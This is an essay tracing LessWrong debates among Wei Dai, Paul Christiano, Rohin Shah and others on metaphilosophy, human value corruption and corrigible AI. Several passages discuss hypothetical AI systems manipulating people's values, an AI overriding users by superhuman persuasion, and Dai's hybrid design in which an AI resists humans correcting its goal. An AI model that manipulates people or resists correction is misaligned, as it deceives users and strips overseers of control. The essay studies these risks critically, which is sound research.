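Dai suggested that Christiano might accept the list but give these problems a lower priority. Christiano agreed, though he said the priority he gave them was significantly lower. He also agreed that people who make strategic decisions about AI should know about the problems, and that any separate work on them should be compatible with his own approach. But he still expected that he and Dai would make different practical recommendations, because they disagreed about how large the problems were. After alignment, he ranked two other dangers highest. AI might give people destructive technology without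 making them better at cooperating, and it might help them build further AI that existing alignment methods did not cover.

Christiano doubted that AI would be an unusually strong influence on people's values. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had shifted values more than AI would, and in ways people had not endorsed. Dai expected AI to eventually handle most or all communication between people, and thought this would affect them more than any earlier change in how they communicate. Christiano granted that the effect would be larger than that of past changes in communication, but said an aligned AI would at least be trying to limit the disruption.

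In the AXRP interview three years later, Christiano sounded more worried. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation, which he said was a minority of the potential humanity was likely to lose. When the interviewer asked about other risks, he said he was most scared that humanity's long effort to decide what it wants might go wrong. AI would change how people talk to one another and think about what is good, and they would not get many attempts. A society that took a bad path would be happy with where it ended up, and nobody outside it could point out the mistake. He said that if he learned that people would reach different views of what is good with AI than without it, he would be scared and would not know which views to trust.

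## Attempts to say what philosophical reasoning is, 2018 to 2019

Dai had asked Christiano for an AI as competent in philosophy as in science, but nobody could describe philosophical competence well enough to build it or test for it. In early 2018 Alex Zhu, a contributor to LessWrong, tried to define something close to it. A year later Dai published his own account of what people are doing when they do philosophy.

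### Who could safely have unlimited power?

Zhu imagined a button that makes one person a million billion times more powerful. That person thinks far faster, becomes more intelligent and can easily overpower everyone else. An angry teenager with that power might kill everybody, but Zhu was uneasy about giving it even to people who mean well. They might fall into an *epistemic pit*, a badly wrong conclusion that takes a huge or even infinite time to escape. They might also do something irreversible without understanding the risks, such as building a superintelligence.

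Zhu used the term *metaphilosophical competence* for the ability to avoid both kinds of failure. Someone with enough of it works out how to reach true beliefs fairly quickly, and makes this a priority. They also understand how hard it is to avoid catastrophe when so much is uncertain, and take more care than most people not to deceive themselves about whether they are doing good.

The thought experiment is relevant to alignment because everyone Zhu considered already has human values. If making most of them all-powerful would be disastrous, an AI could share human values and still ruin the future. Zhu therefore thought that alignment could not be separated from metaphilosophical competence. A newly powerful person also might not be able to put off everything else until they had become wiser, because a nuclear threat or an engineered virus could force them to act first.

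Zhu guessed, without much confidence, that fewer than 100 living people would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe if they had this power. Zhu expected, for example, that the whole world would probably stay religious forever if any religious leader had it. Zhu thought humanity had avoided such catastrophes only because no single ideology had clearly dominated it. A critic replied that more than 1% of people (1% was about 76 million at the time) would let the world go on debating and changing its mind as it does now, while making easy improvements such as preventing nuclear war.

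The critic's estimate seems more plausible, since Zhu gave no reason why almost nobody would leave things alone. But if only slightly more than 1% of people are safe, somebody still has to identify them, and another commenter pointed out that this probably takes some of the same competence. Corrigible AI raises a similar problem, because the outcome depends less on the AI's philosophical competence and more on that of the person giving the orders.

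### Betting against a bad reasoner

Zhu hoped mathematics would help explain philosophical reasoning. In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Zhu interpreted MIRI's agent foundations research, which studies ideal reasoning and choice, as an attempt to formally specify metaphilosophical competence. The main example was *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

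The reasoner can be pictured as selling tickets that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true, with each price set to match the probability it gives the statement. If it charges 50 cents for every ticket in an endless series of provable statements, a trader who spots the pattern can buy all the tickets and make 50 cents on each one, forever. Roughly, a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with a strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently can make unlimited profits at limited risk. This reasoner must eventually raise its prices to meet the criterion. Zhu thought that meeting it was exactly what it means not to stay in an epistemic pit forever.

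This definition is precise, but "eventually" could be a very long time, so it is of limited help to people with a deadline. It also requires bets that can be settled. A proof settles a bet on a mathematical statement, but nothing comparable settles a bet on whether insects matter morally, so a reasoner could hold terrible views about insects without ever losing money.

Dai thought Zhu's use of the term "metaphilosophical competence" was confusing. To him, it would mean the ability to work out how to reason about philosophy, or how to teach an AI to do so. He saw MIRI's work as philosophy about particular subjects, such as decision theory. He wrote that MIRI could solve every open problem on its agenda and still be unable to create an AI that was competent in philosophy. Zhu agreed that the term mixed rationality with philosophical competence, but suspected that anyone with enough of one would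 also have the other.

Zhu's reason was that philosophers treat their intuitions about what concepts should mean the way scientists treat data. Both decide which data are noise and look for a simple hypothesis that fits the rest, though Zhu thought the philosophers' data are extremely sparse and noisy. For example, utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, fits many moral intuitions but not all of them. The same is true of deontology, which judges actions by moral rules and duties. On Zhu's view, philosophy might seem like just another science to a sufficiently rational AI.

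Dai replied by asking where the intuitions come from. People's intuitions differ, and having good ones seems to be an important part of philosophical competence. Zhu's theory does not supply them or a way to decide which to discard. For example, most people feel that a neighbour's suffering matters more than a stranger's. That feeling might be evidence about morality or a bias left over from evolution, and someone has to decide which before fitting a theory to it.

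### Confusing questions and unfamiliar cases

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai began with the idea that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions they have no other established method for answering. This explains when people turn to philosophy but not what they then do, so he went on to ask why some questions are confusing or lack such a method.

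Dai suggested that philosophical questions take people outside their experience. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem researchers call *distributional shift*. Dai wrote that such systems extrapolate essentially at random, whereas people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of answering confidently. His examples included whether moral concern should extend to insects and learning algorithms, and whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. By reasoning about such cases, people may extend what they know in a principled way.

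A commenter thought that ordinary Bayesian updating could explain the confusion. Suppose a gambler starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and the coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row and then tails. That one tail increases the spread of the gambler's beliefs about the bias by about 40%. The gambler feels confused and bets differently until they know more. This models surprise well, but the gambler already knows what a biased coin is and can toss it again. Someone wondering about insects may have no further observation to make and may not yet have thought of the right hypothesis.

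### A slow method for everything

Dai saw no reason to think any problem is impossible for philosophy to solve. Philosophy may be a fully general but very slow method, and its slowness would explain why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people. He thought it sensible to use such a slow method to look for faster ones. People used philosophy to work out how to do science, and then no longer needed it for each scientific question. They likewise used it to develop logic for mathematics and decision theory for decisions. Dai wanted to use philosophy to find a better way of doing philosophy.

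One reader objected that philosophers are good at asking questions but bad at answering them, and that they cut a manageable piece off a big question and leave another science to work on it. Another replied that philosophy does provide answers, because physics is a part of philosophy that people have separated from the rest with certain assumptions. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* later built a definition on a similar idea. In that definition, philosophers break down reality as a whole, which is how the separate fields arise, and researchers in each field break down that field's part of reality.

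A third commenter thought philosophers propose plenty of answers but have few ways to eliminate any, so the plausible ones accumulate. That seems a better diagnosis, though philosophers can eliminate answers if given enough time, which may be very long. The commenter's own exception was the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which philosophers generally accepted for about 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

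Others doubted that turning from philosophy to metaphilosophy would help. One reader wrote that people would be sceptical of somebody who could not understand mathematics and offered to work on metamathematics instead. Another commenter observed that automating something is usually harder than doing it, as people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk. This commenter expected philosophers to solve many particular problems first, with great technical sophistication. They might then notice that a few moves, such as translating a problem into a standard form, had produced many of the solutions, and find reasons to trust those moves on new problems.

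Dai replied that people already know how to "walk" in philosophy, though very slowly. He also thought that a class of problems might be easier to understand than a single problem in it. For example, an AI with a good decision theory might solve a complicated decision problem that its builders barely understood. The example is fair, but the history of decision theory supports the commenter, because people studied particular gambles before anyone had a general theory of choice.

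### Debate without a last round

Dai also compared philosophy to a debate that can go on forever. In mathematics, a proof ends the debate, perhaps after another round or two of corrections. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP, meaning that a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check.

A philosophical argument succeeds only if there is a good reply to every objection, and each reply must survive further objections. Computer scientists can classify some problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in this way. Dai suspected that no fixed number of rounds would be enough for all philosophical problems. This matters for AI safety because researchers had proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI, in which two systems argue before a human judge. If Dai is right, a judge who stops after a fixed number of rounds may choose a side that would have lost if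 the debate had continued.

One reader attributed the difference between mathematics and philosophy to the individual steps of an argument. Mathematicians can break a proof down into basic steps they have agreed to accept, and check each one. Philosophers have no agreed set of basic steps, and an argument nobody has thought of yet may discredit any step they take. They can still make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up.

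### The General Turing Machine

Dai's most exact comparison was with a kind of Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the usual picture, the machine writes an answer and stops. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber studied machines that run forever and may change what they have already written. The output of such a machine converges if the symbol at each position on the tape eventually stops changing. Dai counted a problem as solved if the machine makes only finitely many edits and ends up with the right answer.

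Such a machine can eventually give the right answer to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. It first prints "never halts", then runs the program one step at a time and changes the answer to "halts" if the program stops. If a program stops after ten billion steps and the machine runs a billion steps an hour, the tape wrongly reads "never halts" for ten hours, after which the machine corrects it and makes no more changes. If the program never stops, the first answer is correct and the machine never changes it.

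The machine therefore ends up with the right answer for every program, although Turing proved that no ordinary program can solve the halting problem. This does not contradict his proof, because the machine never indicates that its answer is final. Someone who reads "never halts" after nine hours cannot tell whether that answer will stand or the program will halt an hour later. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. If there were, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by waiting that long and reading the tape.

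Dai thought that in philosophy, too, people keep changing their minds as new arguments come in, and never really know when they have reached the right answer.

*The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, a paper about similar machines, argues that people can accept output that may change. If a program calculates a number to more and more digits, its user can stop waiting once there are enough. But the first few digits are already nearly right, whereas an early answer of "never halts" is completely wrong if the program being tested later halts. An early answer to a philosophical question can also be completely wrong. A society that wrongly decides that simulated people are conscious may replace its whole population with them before it corrects the mistake.

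The comparison also makes philosophy look more reliable than it may be. A machine that can edit its answers might switch between "yes" and "no" forever, and human philosophy might never settle either. Even if it does, people might settle on a false answer.

Dai asked what you would do if a machine like this were your only way to solve important problems. His answer was that you would try to find out how it works and make copies, and if you couldn't, you would surround it with layers of protection. For philosophy, he thought such protection meant stopping technological progress, or having AI take its goals from simulated people in a safe virtual environment, much as Christiano had proposed in 2012.

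Engineers could also train an AI to imitate the machine from its visible behaviour. Suppose they watch it work on a million programs for an hour each, and train an AI to predict what will be on the tape. The AI learns to answer "never halts" for every program that runs for more than an hour, which matches everything the engineers observed but is wrong for every program that stops later. Dai gave two general reasons to expect trouble: the machine may have internal states that the engineers cannot see, and unless they already understand how it works, they have no good way to know whether the imitation will converge to the same answers.

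### Proposing, judging and changing

To show what an AI might miss, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. People propose new ideas, arguments and objections, some kinds more often than others.
2. They evaluate the ones they already have.
3. What they have read and thought changes some hidden state in them, which affects what they propose and how they judge it.

Judging seems the easiest part to copy, because people can rate arguments and an AI can learn to predict the ratings. A computer could then search for the arguments with the highest predicted ratings. Dai thought there was some chance this would work. But he did not see how anyone without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would not lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

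The way people propose arguments may protect them from flaws in their judgement. Suppose an AI judge wrongly approves one bad argument in a million. A philosopher who reads a thousand arguments a year will probably never come across one that would fool it. A search through a billion bad arguments will find about a thousand that would, and some of them may get higher ratings than any sound argument. Dai mentioned that engineers might guard against inputs that exploit a model's errors, but they would need to recognise such inputs.

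Changes in how a philosopher reasons are harder for an AI to copy when her papers don't mention them. For example, after reading about the Repugnant Conclusion, she may come to distrust all her intuitions about very large numbers. If her later papers state her new opinions but don't mention this distrust, an AI that learns from them could copy the opinions without learning to revise them as she would.

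Dai thought it would be very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture how people propose ideas, because there was too little training data. Dai thought the same about how people's hidden state changes, because nobody can observe it. The claim about proposing ideas now looks weaker, since language models easily produce philosophical arguments. But the ideas they propose may still differ from those a good philosopher would think of, and the claim about hidden state does not depend on how much text is available.

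### William_S's many models

William_S doubted that people could ever know they had "solved" metaphilosophy. In the comments, he suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophy and checking them against one another and against human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models went on agreeing as they improved, people could become more confident in them and take an action that most of the models rated as good. The models would not have to give the same answer, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. He was optimistic that this might work fairly early, though he said his optimism was not well justified and might be wishful.

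Dai answered that such models could easily share an error because nobody knew to test for it. They might all fail on whole classes of philosophical problem, and people would not notice if they had not yet realised those problems existed. He said the plan could lead to good outcomes but was much riskier than understanding philosophy properly or protecting a group of people while they thought.

The models' agreement is more reliable if they make different mistakes. If ten models each miss a danger one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion cases. If they learned from the same books and share a blind spot, all ten may miss it one time in ten. An advantage of William_S's rule is that a model that predicts a disaster can object without finding the right answer, but Dai was worried about disasters that none of the models would predict.

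Dai's preferred alternative also has gaps. He imagined putting some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe and productive place, where they could think without time pressure and delegate work to other reasoning processes if they chose. He had not worked out the details but did not think this would be hugely difficult. Someone would have to choose the group's members and the rules for how they treat one another, and those choices could affect the group's conclusions.

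Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone built human-level AI. He described work on it as having a small chance of a large benefit. He thought someone had to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he did not know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress, and he did not expect even the evidence to be very persuasive.

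### If philosophy is an ordinary science

All of this assumes that philosophy needs a theory of its own. Rohin Shah suggested in 2019 that philosophy might be easy to automate, and *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted in April 2026, bases a similar argument on Williamson's view that philosophy is one science among others. It argues in part that if philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than through rare visionaries, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once.

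The post also sets out Williamson's view that a philosopher who works on the theory of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds, not the word "bird" or people's concept of a bird. Williamson usually defends his position by arguing that a supposed difference between philosophy and science is trivial or misdescribes one of them.

One commenter thought philosophy still differed from geometry in what it can take for granted. Geometers can define points and lines and then prove theorems about them, whereas philosophers have to ask how people form categories, and must use categories to do it. Another commenter doubted that anyone could formalise philosophical thinking without understanding thinking, which in turn requires understanding consciousness. People would then have to start with informal philosophy about consciousness, which is the kind of reasoning they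 had hoped to formalise.

The post's writer had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but now tentatively sided with Dai. Dai replied that a better understanding of mathematics and science has let people formalise those subjects, make faster progress in them and build AI that is better at them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people's understanding of it lags so far behind. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* earlier that year, someone who appears to be Dai had likewise attributed much of the difficulty of making AI good at philosophy to the lack of a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be.

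Williamson and Dai may partly mean different things by "philosophy". Williamson is describing an academic subject in which thousands of people do fairly orderly work. Dai uses the word for questions that people have no workable method for answering, which are hard almost by definition. AI could therefore automate most of what philosophy departments do, as Williamson's view implies, without becoming reliable on the questions that worry Dai.

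Readers of the writer's earlier version also disagreed about whether people could check an AI's philosophical answers. One expected answers in any field to be far easier to check than to find, which would let people follow the AI's progress. Another gave chess as a counterexample, since confirming that a move is the best one is generally no easier than finding it. Philosophy might be similar if every argument has to survive a whole tree of objections and replies. The first reader answered that a conclusion people can support only by searching the whole tree is not much use as knowledge, and that neither a person nor an AI should base decisions on it.

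## The 2019 argument from philosophical difficulty and Rohin Shah's reply

Christiano's plans for aligning AI, like most others, depend on people to train the system, correct its mistakes and tell it what they want. In two short LessWrong posts, Dai questioned whether people are safe enough for this role. He published "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" on 13 December 2018 and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" on 16 December, two months before his account of philosophical reasoning. Both are now listed first on *Human-AI Safety*, the site's index page for the subject. In February 2019 Dai relied on them in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, and Shah replied that corrigible AI and careful overseers might be enough.

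### Human safety problems

A machine-learning system can fail on inputs unlike its training data. It can also fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, to make the system get it wrong. Dai saw no reason why human values should not have similar weaknesses, and called the resulting dangers human safety problems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description that compares a person to "a really badly designed AI" that nobody understands and that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

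The comparison made Dai more pessimistic. He had thought people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought they probably behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, and badly almost everywhere outside it.

One reader trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that a gut feeling may be all that stops someone whose grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but he doubted that instinct would help in unfamiliar cases. He gave the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving the creatures first is enough if they will never be run again, and whether it matters that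 identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving everything running is also risky, because if the creatures don't matter, it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should act as checks on each other.

Another reader asked how someone's values could be wrong. If a classifier labels a cat as a truck, we can check the label against the cat, but people's values seem to be the only standard for judging those values. Dai had no definitive answer. He said that a value with a deep philosophical justification seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain, and he thought random reactions to alien situations were more like the cosmic ray case. This is plausible, but somebody still has to decide which reactions are random. The definition of value corruption as a change that people would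 reject on careful reflection helps only if their reflection is still sound.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was too harsh. A classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it learned from, whereas explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one people evolved in. He expected quick moral intuitions to fail in strange conditions, but thought people might notice this by reasoning. Dai answered that reasoning might eventually lead people to the right view, given enough time and friendly company, but perhaps only the few who are especially good at it. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which reasoning had already failed to protect people from human persuaders. Others were able to resist Nazism partly because it had not persuaded them, but if AI systems handle most conversations, fewer people may be left outside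 their influence.

### Corruption by accident and on purpose

An AI that is only trying to help could corrupt someone's values in several ways. It might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games or social media. If it tried many options to find what a person most wants, it could in effect be searching for an adversarial example, something that triggers a strong desire without being good for them. It might also sincerely offer a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepted that new technology would create some of these dangers even without AI, but he expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up invention more than people's understanding of how to handle the results.

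Other AIs might corrupt people on purpose. Dai expected a world with many AI systems, some working for owners who would gain from changing other people's values, even if everyone else lost more than the owners gained. He thought attack would be easier than defence because an attacker can measure success. An AI trying to win support for its owner can test a thousand messages and count how many people each one persuades. The AI protecting those people has no such simple measure, because it has to tell manipulation from useful information. It could block all outside contact, but then they would also stop learning from one another.

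That last option is easier for people who are certain of their values. They can tell their AI to block any message that might change those values, but someone still trying to work out what is right can't do this without giving up the attempt. Dai therefore expected people with simple, fixed values to have an advantage over people who were uncertain.

Shah saw deliberate manipulation as one case of a wider problem, in which competing AI systems do harm even though each is aligned with its owner. He asked why Dai had singled out manipulation, and said he would rather prevent such competition. Dai answered that AI systems might be able to settle their conflicts by merging, but the terms would probably reflect how much power each side already had. If manipulation had already favoured people with simple values, a peaceful merger would preserve their advantage. This is a good reason to treat manipulation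 as a separate problem, though it does not show that people need philosophy rather than a ban.

### An AI that could recover from its users' mistakes

Dai's December posts also proposed a remedy, which he called a hybrid approach. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what a group of idealised humans would conclude. These might be detailed simulations of people's brains, living together in a safe and familiar virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. As with the 2012 proposal, running the simulation would take far too much computing power, so Dai suggested giving the AI a hint that it could serve this goal for the time being by learning from real people. If their values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised group's conclusions directly. Dai said that a hint from Nesov had led to the idea.

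At first Shah trusted real people more than simulated ones, because real people have to live with what they decide. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself. A simulated person in a comfortable environment might never learn this. Christiano and Dai replied that the idealised people could choose to have such an experience when they felt ready for it, and Shah withdrew the objection.

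The more serious problem is that the AI, as Dai wrote, should resist any attempt by real humans to change its ultimate goal, since they might be corrupt in some way it could not yet detect. Yudkowsky had rejected designs with this property in 2001 because the builders could not correct a mistake in the goal. If the builders of Dai's AI described the idealised people badly, the AI might treat their attempts to fix the description as evidence of corruption.

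Shah hoped to avoid all this by training the people who supervise AI not to have human safety problems. He imagined that AI would learn from these highly trained supervisors to consider whether humanity was ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether anyone could reliably train people not to be corrupted by such power. Shah agreed that this might be a problem but was not sure it would make the plan fail.

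### The five routes

By February 2019 Dai could list five ways things might still go well. The first three were his own and correspond to the three designs he compared in 2013. Other people had suggested the last two, which made him slightly more optimistic.

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that into the AI, which then solves the philosophical problems.
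3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after building AI but before settling space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI's help.
5. AI systems are corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI keeps them safe and gets them a fair share of the universe until they succeed.

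The post describes the obstacles only in general terms, as human safety problems, competition and the difficulty of coordinating, but readers can infer how they apply. Philosophers who want to solve all the important problems in advance need everyone else to wait, but a competitor can launch an AI without their answers. A theory of metaphilosophy would save them most of that work, but nobody has one. An AI that learns from people may copy their errors, and it may miss the unobservable changes in a philosopher's thinking that Dai described in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*.

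A long halt to technology would work only if every group able to continue agreed to stop and kept to the agreement. Dai got the figure of thousands or millions of years from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Dai's own guess was at least a century, but he saw little strategic difference between the two, presumably because even a hundred-year pause would need nearly the same agreement.

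The plan that relies on corrigible AI does not require universal agreement, but five conditions must hold. Builders must make AI corrigible, some users must care about philosophy, their AI must protect both them and their share of resources, enough other users must also care about philosophy for the future to be mostly good, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime. To use an invented number, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would have only about a 33% chance of holding, so the plan would probably fail even though each step was likely to succeed.

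The same arithmetic also supports Dai's opponents, because only one route has to succeed. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time. Dai's argument therefore depends on the routes tending to fail together. This is plausible, since competition and persuasive AI could block several at once, but Dai did not try to estimate how likely that is.

A commenter called Shmi dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination, since there might be ways Dai had not thought of. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete. He asked whether it was at least some evidence of difficulty that people had looked for a while and found only approaches that seemed hard. Shmi agreed that it was, but gave an example from physics in which such evidence had been misleading. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years because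 of a mathematical flaw that seemed unavoidable. Physicists elsewhere developed it into their most precise theory, although, according to Shmi, it is still mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspected that alignment researchers could likewise make adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The physicists, however, could compare their predictions with experiments, so they knew the theory worked despite its flaw.

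A later comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggested replacing philosophy with science wherever possible. Scientists have answered many questions that philosophers used to discuss, and people who can build minds may eventually learn enough to answer questions about consciousness too. For ethics, the commenter looked to evolutionary psychology, perhaps with computer simulations to test its theories. Such research would explain why people have the moral feelings they do, but they would still have to decide which ones to trust.

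Another reader proposed that people never act irreversibly on a philosophical answer, and that different groups try different answers at different times, much as someone changes philosophies over a lifetime. The reader admitted that this could mean giving up an enormous amount of value. The proposal also doesn't settle what to do about other people's choices. Someone else pointed out that if everyone decides how to use their own share of the universe, everyone may be horrified by what somebody else is doing.

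### How good the future has to be

William_S challenged the whole list by asking how right the answers need to be. A route that looks hopeless for reaching the best possible future might still lead to a pretty good one. By that he meant something like human-descended beings living happy lives, even if they missed some larger opportunity.

Dai's reply depended partly on an unusual idea from another of his posts, "Beyond Astronomical Waste", that the most valuable thing people could do might be to influence universes bigger or richer than their own. If this is possible, a civilisation that never learns how could lose far more than its own galaxy is worth. If it turns out to be impossible or not worthwhile, people lose nothing by leaving the question unsolved, and Dai gave this as an example of how they might get lucky. William_S said that Dai's position made more sense to him in this light.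 But someone who doubts that people can influence other universes will find little reason to worry in this argument.

Dai then asked him about the second of the December posts, which concerns more immediate dangers. If AI can corrupt people's values, it threatens the pretty good future as well as the best one. Dai wrote that much more philosophical progress would be one way to solve those problems and that he saw few others. William_S did not reply.

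That was the better answer, because even the modest aim of human-descended beings living happy lives requires those beings to be conscious. A population that replaced itself with unconscious programs would miss that aim even if it had never considered other universes. Still, people could avoid this disaster by refusing to replace themselves until they understood consciousness better. William_S's objection therefore works against the claim that people need all the answers, but even his modest future seems to require some answers, or the patience to wait for them.

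### Careful overseers

Shah replied with the opinion he planned to publish in his newsletter. He called the problem real but was unsure how important it was. He was most optimistic that the route through corrigible AI would "just work", because enough of the people overseeing AI would care about these questions to solve them. He also thought the problem was more about humans than about AI, but said he had not thought about it enough to be confident.

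Dai objected that users who care about philosophy would also need protection from value corruption, and he had seen no plausible plan for this that avoided solving hard philosophical problems. Shah agreed that corrigible AI and good overseers did not clearly solve deliberate corruption, which he saw as a problem of incentives that policy might reduce. Accidental corruption worried him less because many people were already thinking about how values might drift, and he expected careful overseers to do so too. If they told a corrigible AI about this concern, he argued, it would try not to change their values.

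Dai doubted that the overseers would be in control. Companies compete for customers, so each company's AI would probably have to do what its users demanded, and many users would not be careful. The companies might agree to keep dangerous choices away from users, but then someone else could steal or reinvent the technology and offer what the companies had refused. Even if the agreement held, it would give the companies and their overseers tremendous power, which could corrupt them.

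Shah accepted that the overseers' power was a problem. He expected AI systems to obey their users, but he hoped that the overseers would keep most of the power and that governments would stop users from seriously harming others. He also said he would be quite afraid of a democracy in which ordinary users directed powerful AI, even if nobody's values had been corrupted. This position narrows the disagreement about users but makes Shah's plan depend even more on the few people who oversee AI.

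Dai also worried that, in a fast-moving world, an AI learning what its user wants might have to ask about many things, and that the questions themselves could do harm. Suppose an AI helping a grieving widow plan her week asks whether she would like to talk to a convincing simulation of her husband. She had never thought of this, and now she wants nothing else. The AI was checking what she wanted, as a corrigible AI should, but an AI can intend to be careful and still not know which questions are safe to ask.

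Shah replied that this problem did not depend on AI, since the widow could have had the same thought by herself. He said that if people wanted a theory of which questions corrupt values, they could develop one with AI's help, while the AI held back any question that might be dangerous. People could also learn caution with AI's help, he said, and he thought the AI was unlikely to do something risky in the meantime.

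But an AI that holds back a question must still decide what to do. In December Dai had pointed out that a very cautious AI might be paralysed, or might have to make many poor decisions just because they seemed safe. Shah's answer works well for questions that can wait, but less well when competitors press ahead. An AI also needs some idea of what corruption is before it can know which questions to hold back.

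### Could corrigible AI help solve metaphilosophy?

Shah then asked whether Dai's objections also ruled out the other routes, and why an AI that had learned philosophy from people would be any safer if users and overseers could become corrupted. Dai answered that an AI with a solution to metaphilosophy, or with the hybrid design, could undo the damage once it was powerful enough, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. To the user, this would feel just like another attempt at corruption. It would differ only if the AI was right, which the user would have no way to check.

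Shah asked why the overseer and a corrigible AI could not solve metaphilosophy or build the hybrid system together. He argued that anything people could do now should become easier with such an AI. His reply applied deferral to philosophical method. Christiano had likewise argued that people could work on controlling AI and leave metaphilosophy as a separate problem.

Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people had made little progress on it by the time they built human-level AI, the AI probably would not help much with it, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. He also wanted the hybrid design to have as long a head start as possible, because an AI that switched to it later probably could not undo the corruption that had already happened.

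Shah found two possible claims in this reply. Dai might mean that if metaphilosophy is very hard, AI will not be able to solve it. That could be true, but it would be true whether or not people worked on the problem now, so it gives them no reason to start. Or Dai might mean that AI will be unable to help because people did not work on the problem beforehand. Shah thought this was false. The best reason he could think of for believing it was that an AI might conclude from the neglect that people did not care about metaphilosophy, but people could tell the AI that they did.

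This is Shah's best argument in the thread, but it leaves out a third possibility, that early work might help people judge the AI's answers even if the AI didn't need that work to produce them. Similarly, a patient who knows some medicine is harder for a doctor to fool. Dai made this point only near the end of the exchange, when he asked how people who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them with philosophy or pushing them "off the rails".

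### Does AI widen the gap?

Shah also noticed that he had been confusing the claim that technology will advance faster than philosophy with the claim that AI will make the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would. Technology already outpaces philosophy without AI, so only the second claim makes AI a special cause of the problem. He had probably agreed with the second claim before, but was no longer sure.

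Suppose, for illustration, that technology advances by 10 units a year and philosophy by 1. Suppose also that people will be able to replace themselves with simulations after 100 units of technology, but need 20 units of philosophy to decide wisely whether they should.

| Invented case | Years until people can do it | Philosophy by then | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI makes both 10 times faster | 1 | 10 | 10 |
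| AI makes technology 10 times faster and philosophy 2 times faster | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| AI makes technology 10 times faster and philosophy 15 times faster | 1 | 15 | 5 |

Technology outpaces philosophy in every row, and people are never ready in time. But AI leaves them less prepared only in the third row, and in the last row it helps. Shah's simplest guess was like the second row, where AI speeds up technology and philosophy equally, so people face the decision with as much philosophy as they would have had without AI. However, they have one year instead of ten to notice that they are unprepared, which matters if some ways of correcting a mistake, such as elections, do not speed up too.

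Dai expected something like the third row. The obvious way to speed up philosophy was to train machine-learning systems on what philosophers write and say, but he considered this riskier than leaving the work to humans. Nobody had proposed a better method, so people would have to accept either that risk or a faster-growing gap. He also expected companies to spend much more on technical ability, which customers would pay for, than on philosophical ability. This could leave AI even more skewed toward technical ability than people are.

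Shah replied that technology would also be hard to automate, because many experiments take place in the real world and produce little data, while philosophers have put a lot of writing on the internet. He called this a "just-so story", but thought it might favour philosophy slightly. He had also suggested that philosophy might have more room to improve, since humans can only just do it and animals cannot do it at all. He said this rested on intuitions that were extremely fragile and probably wrong.

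He expected no great difference mainly because, if powerful AI arrived soon, its developers would probably have produced it in much the same way as nature produced humans. He therefore expected it to have roughly the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as people. He was thinking of systems such as AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, and GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced that month.

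Dai answered that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. More importantly, experiments show scientists when they are wrong. Even a few results can keep an AI's scientific research on track, so people can push it much harder than an AI's philosophy, which they have no comparable way to check.

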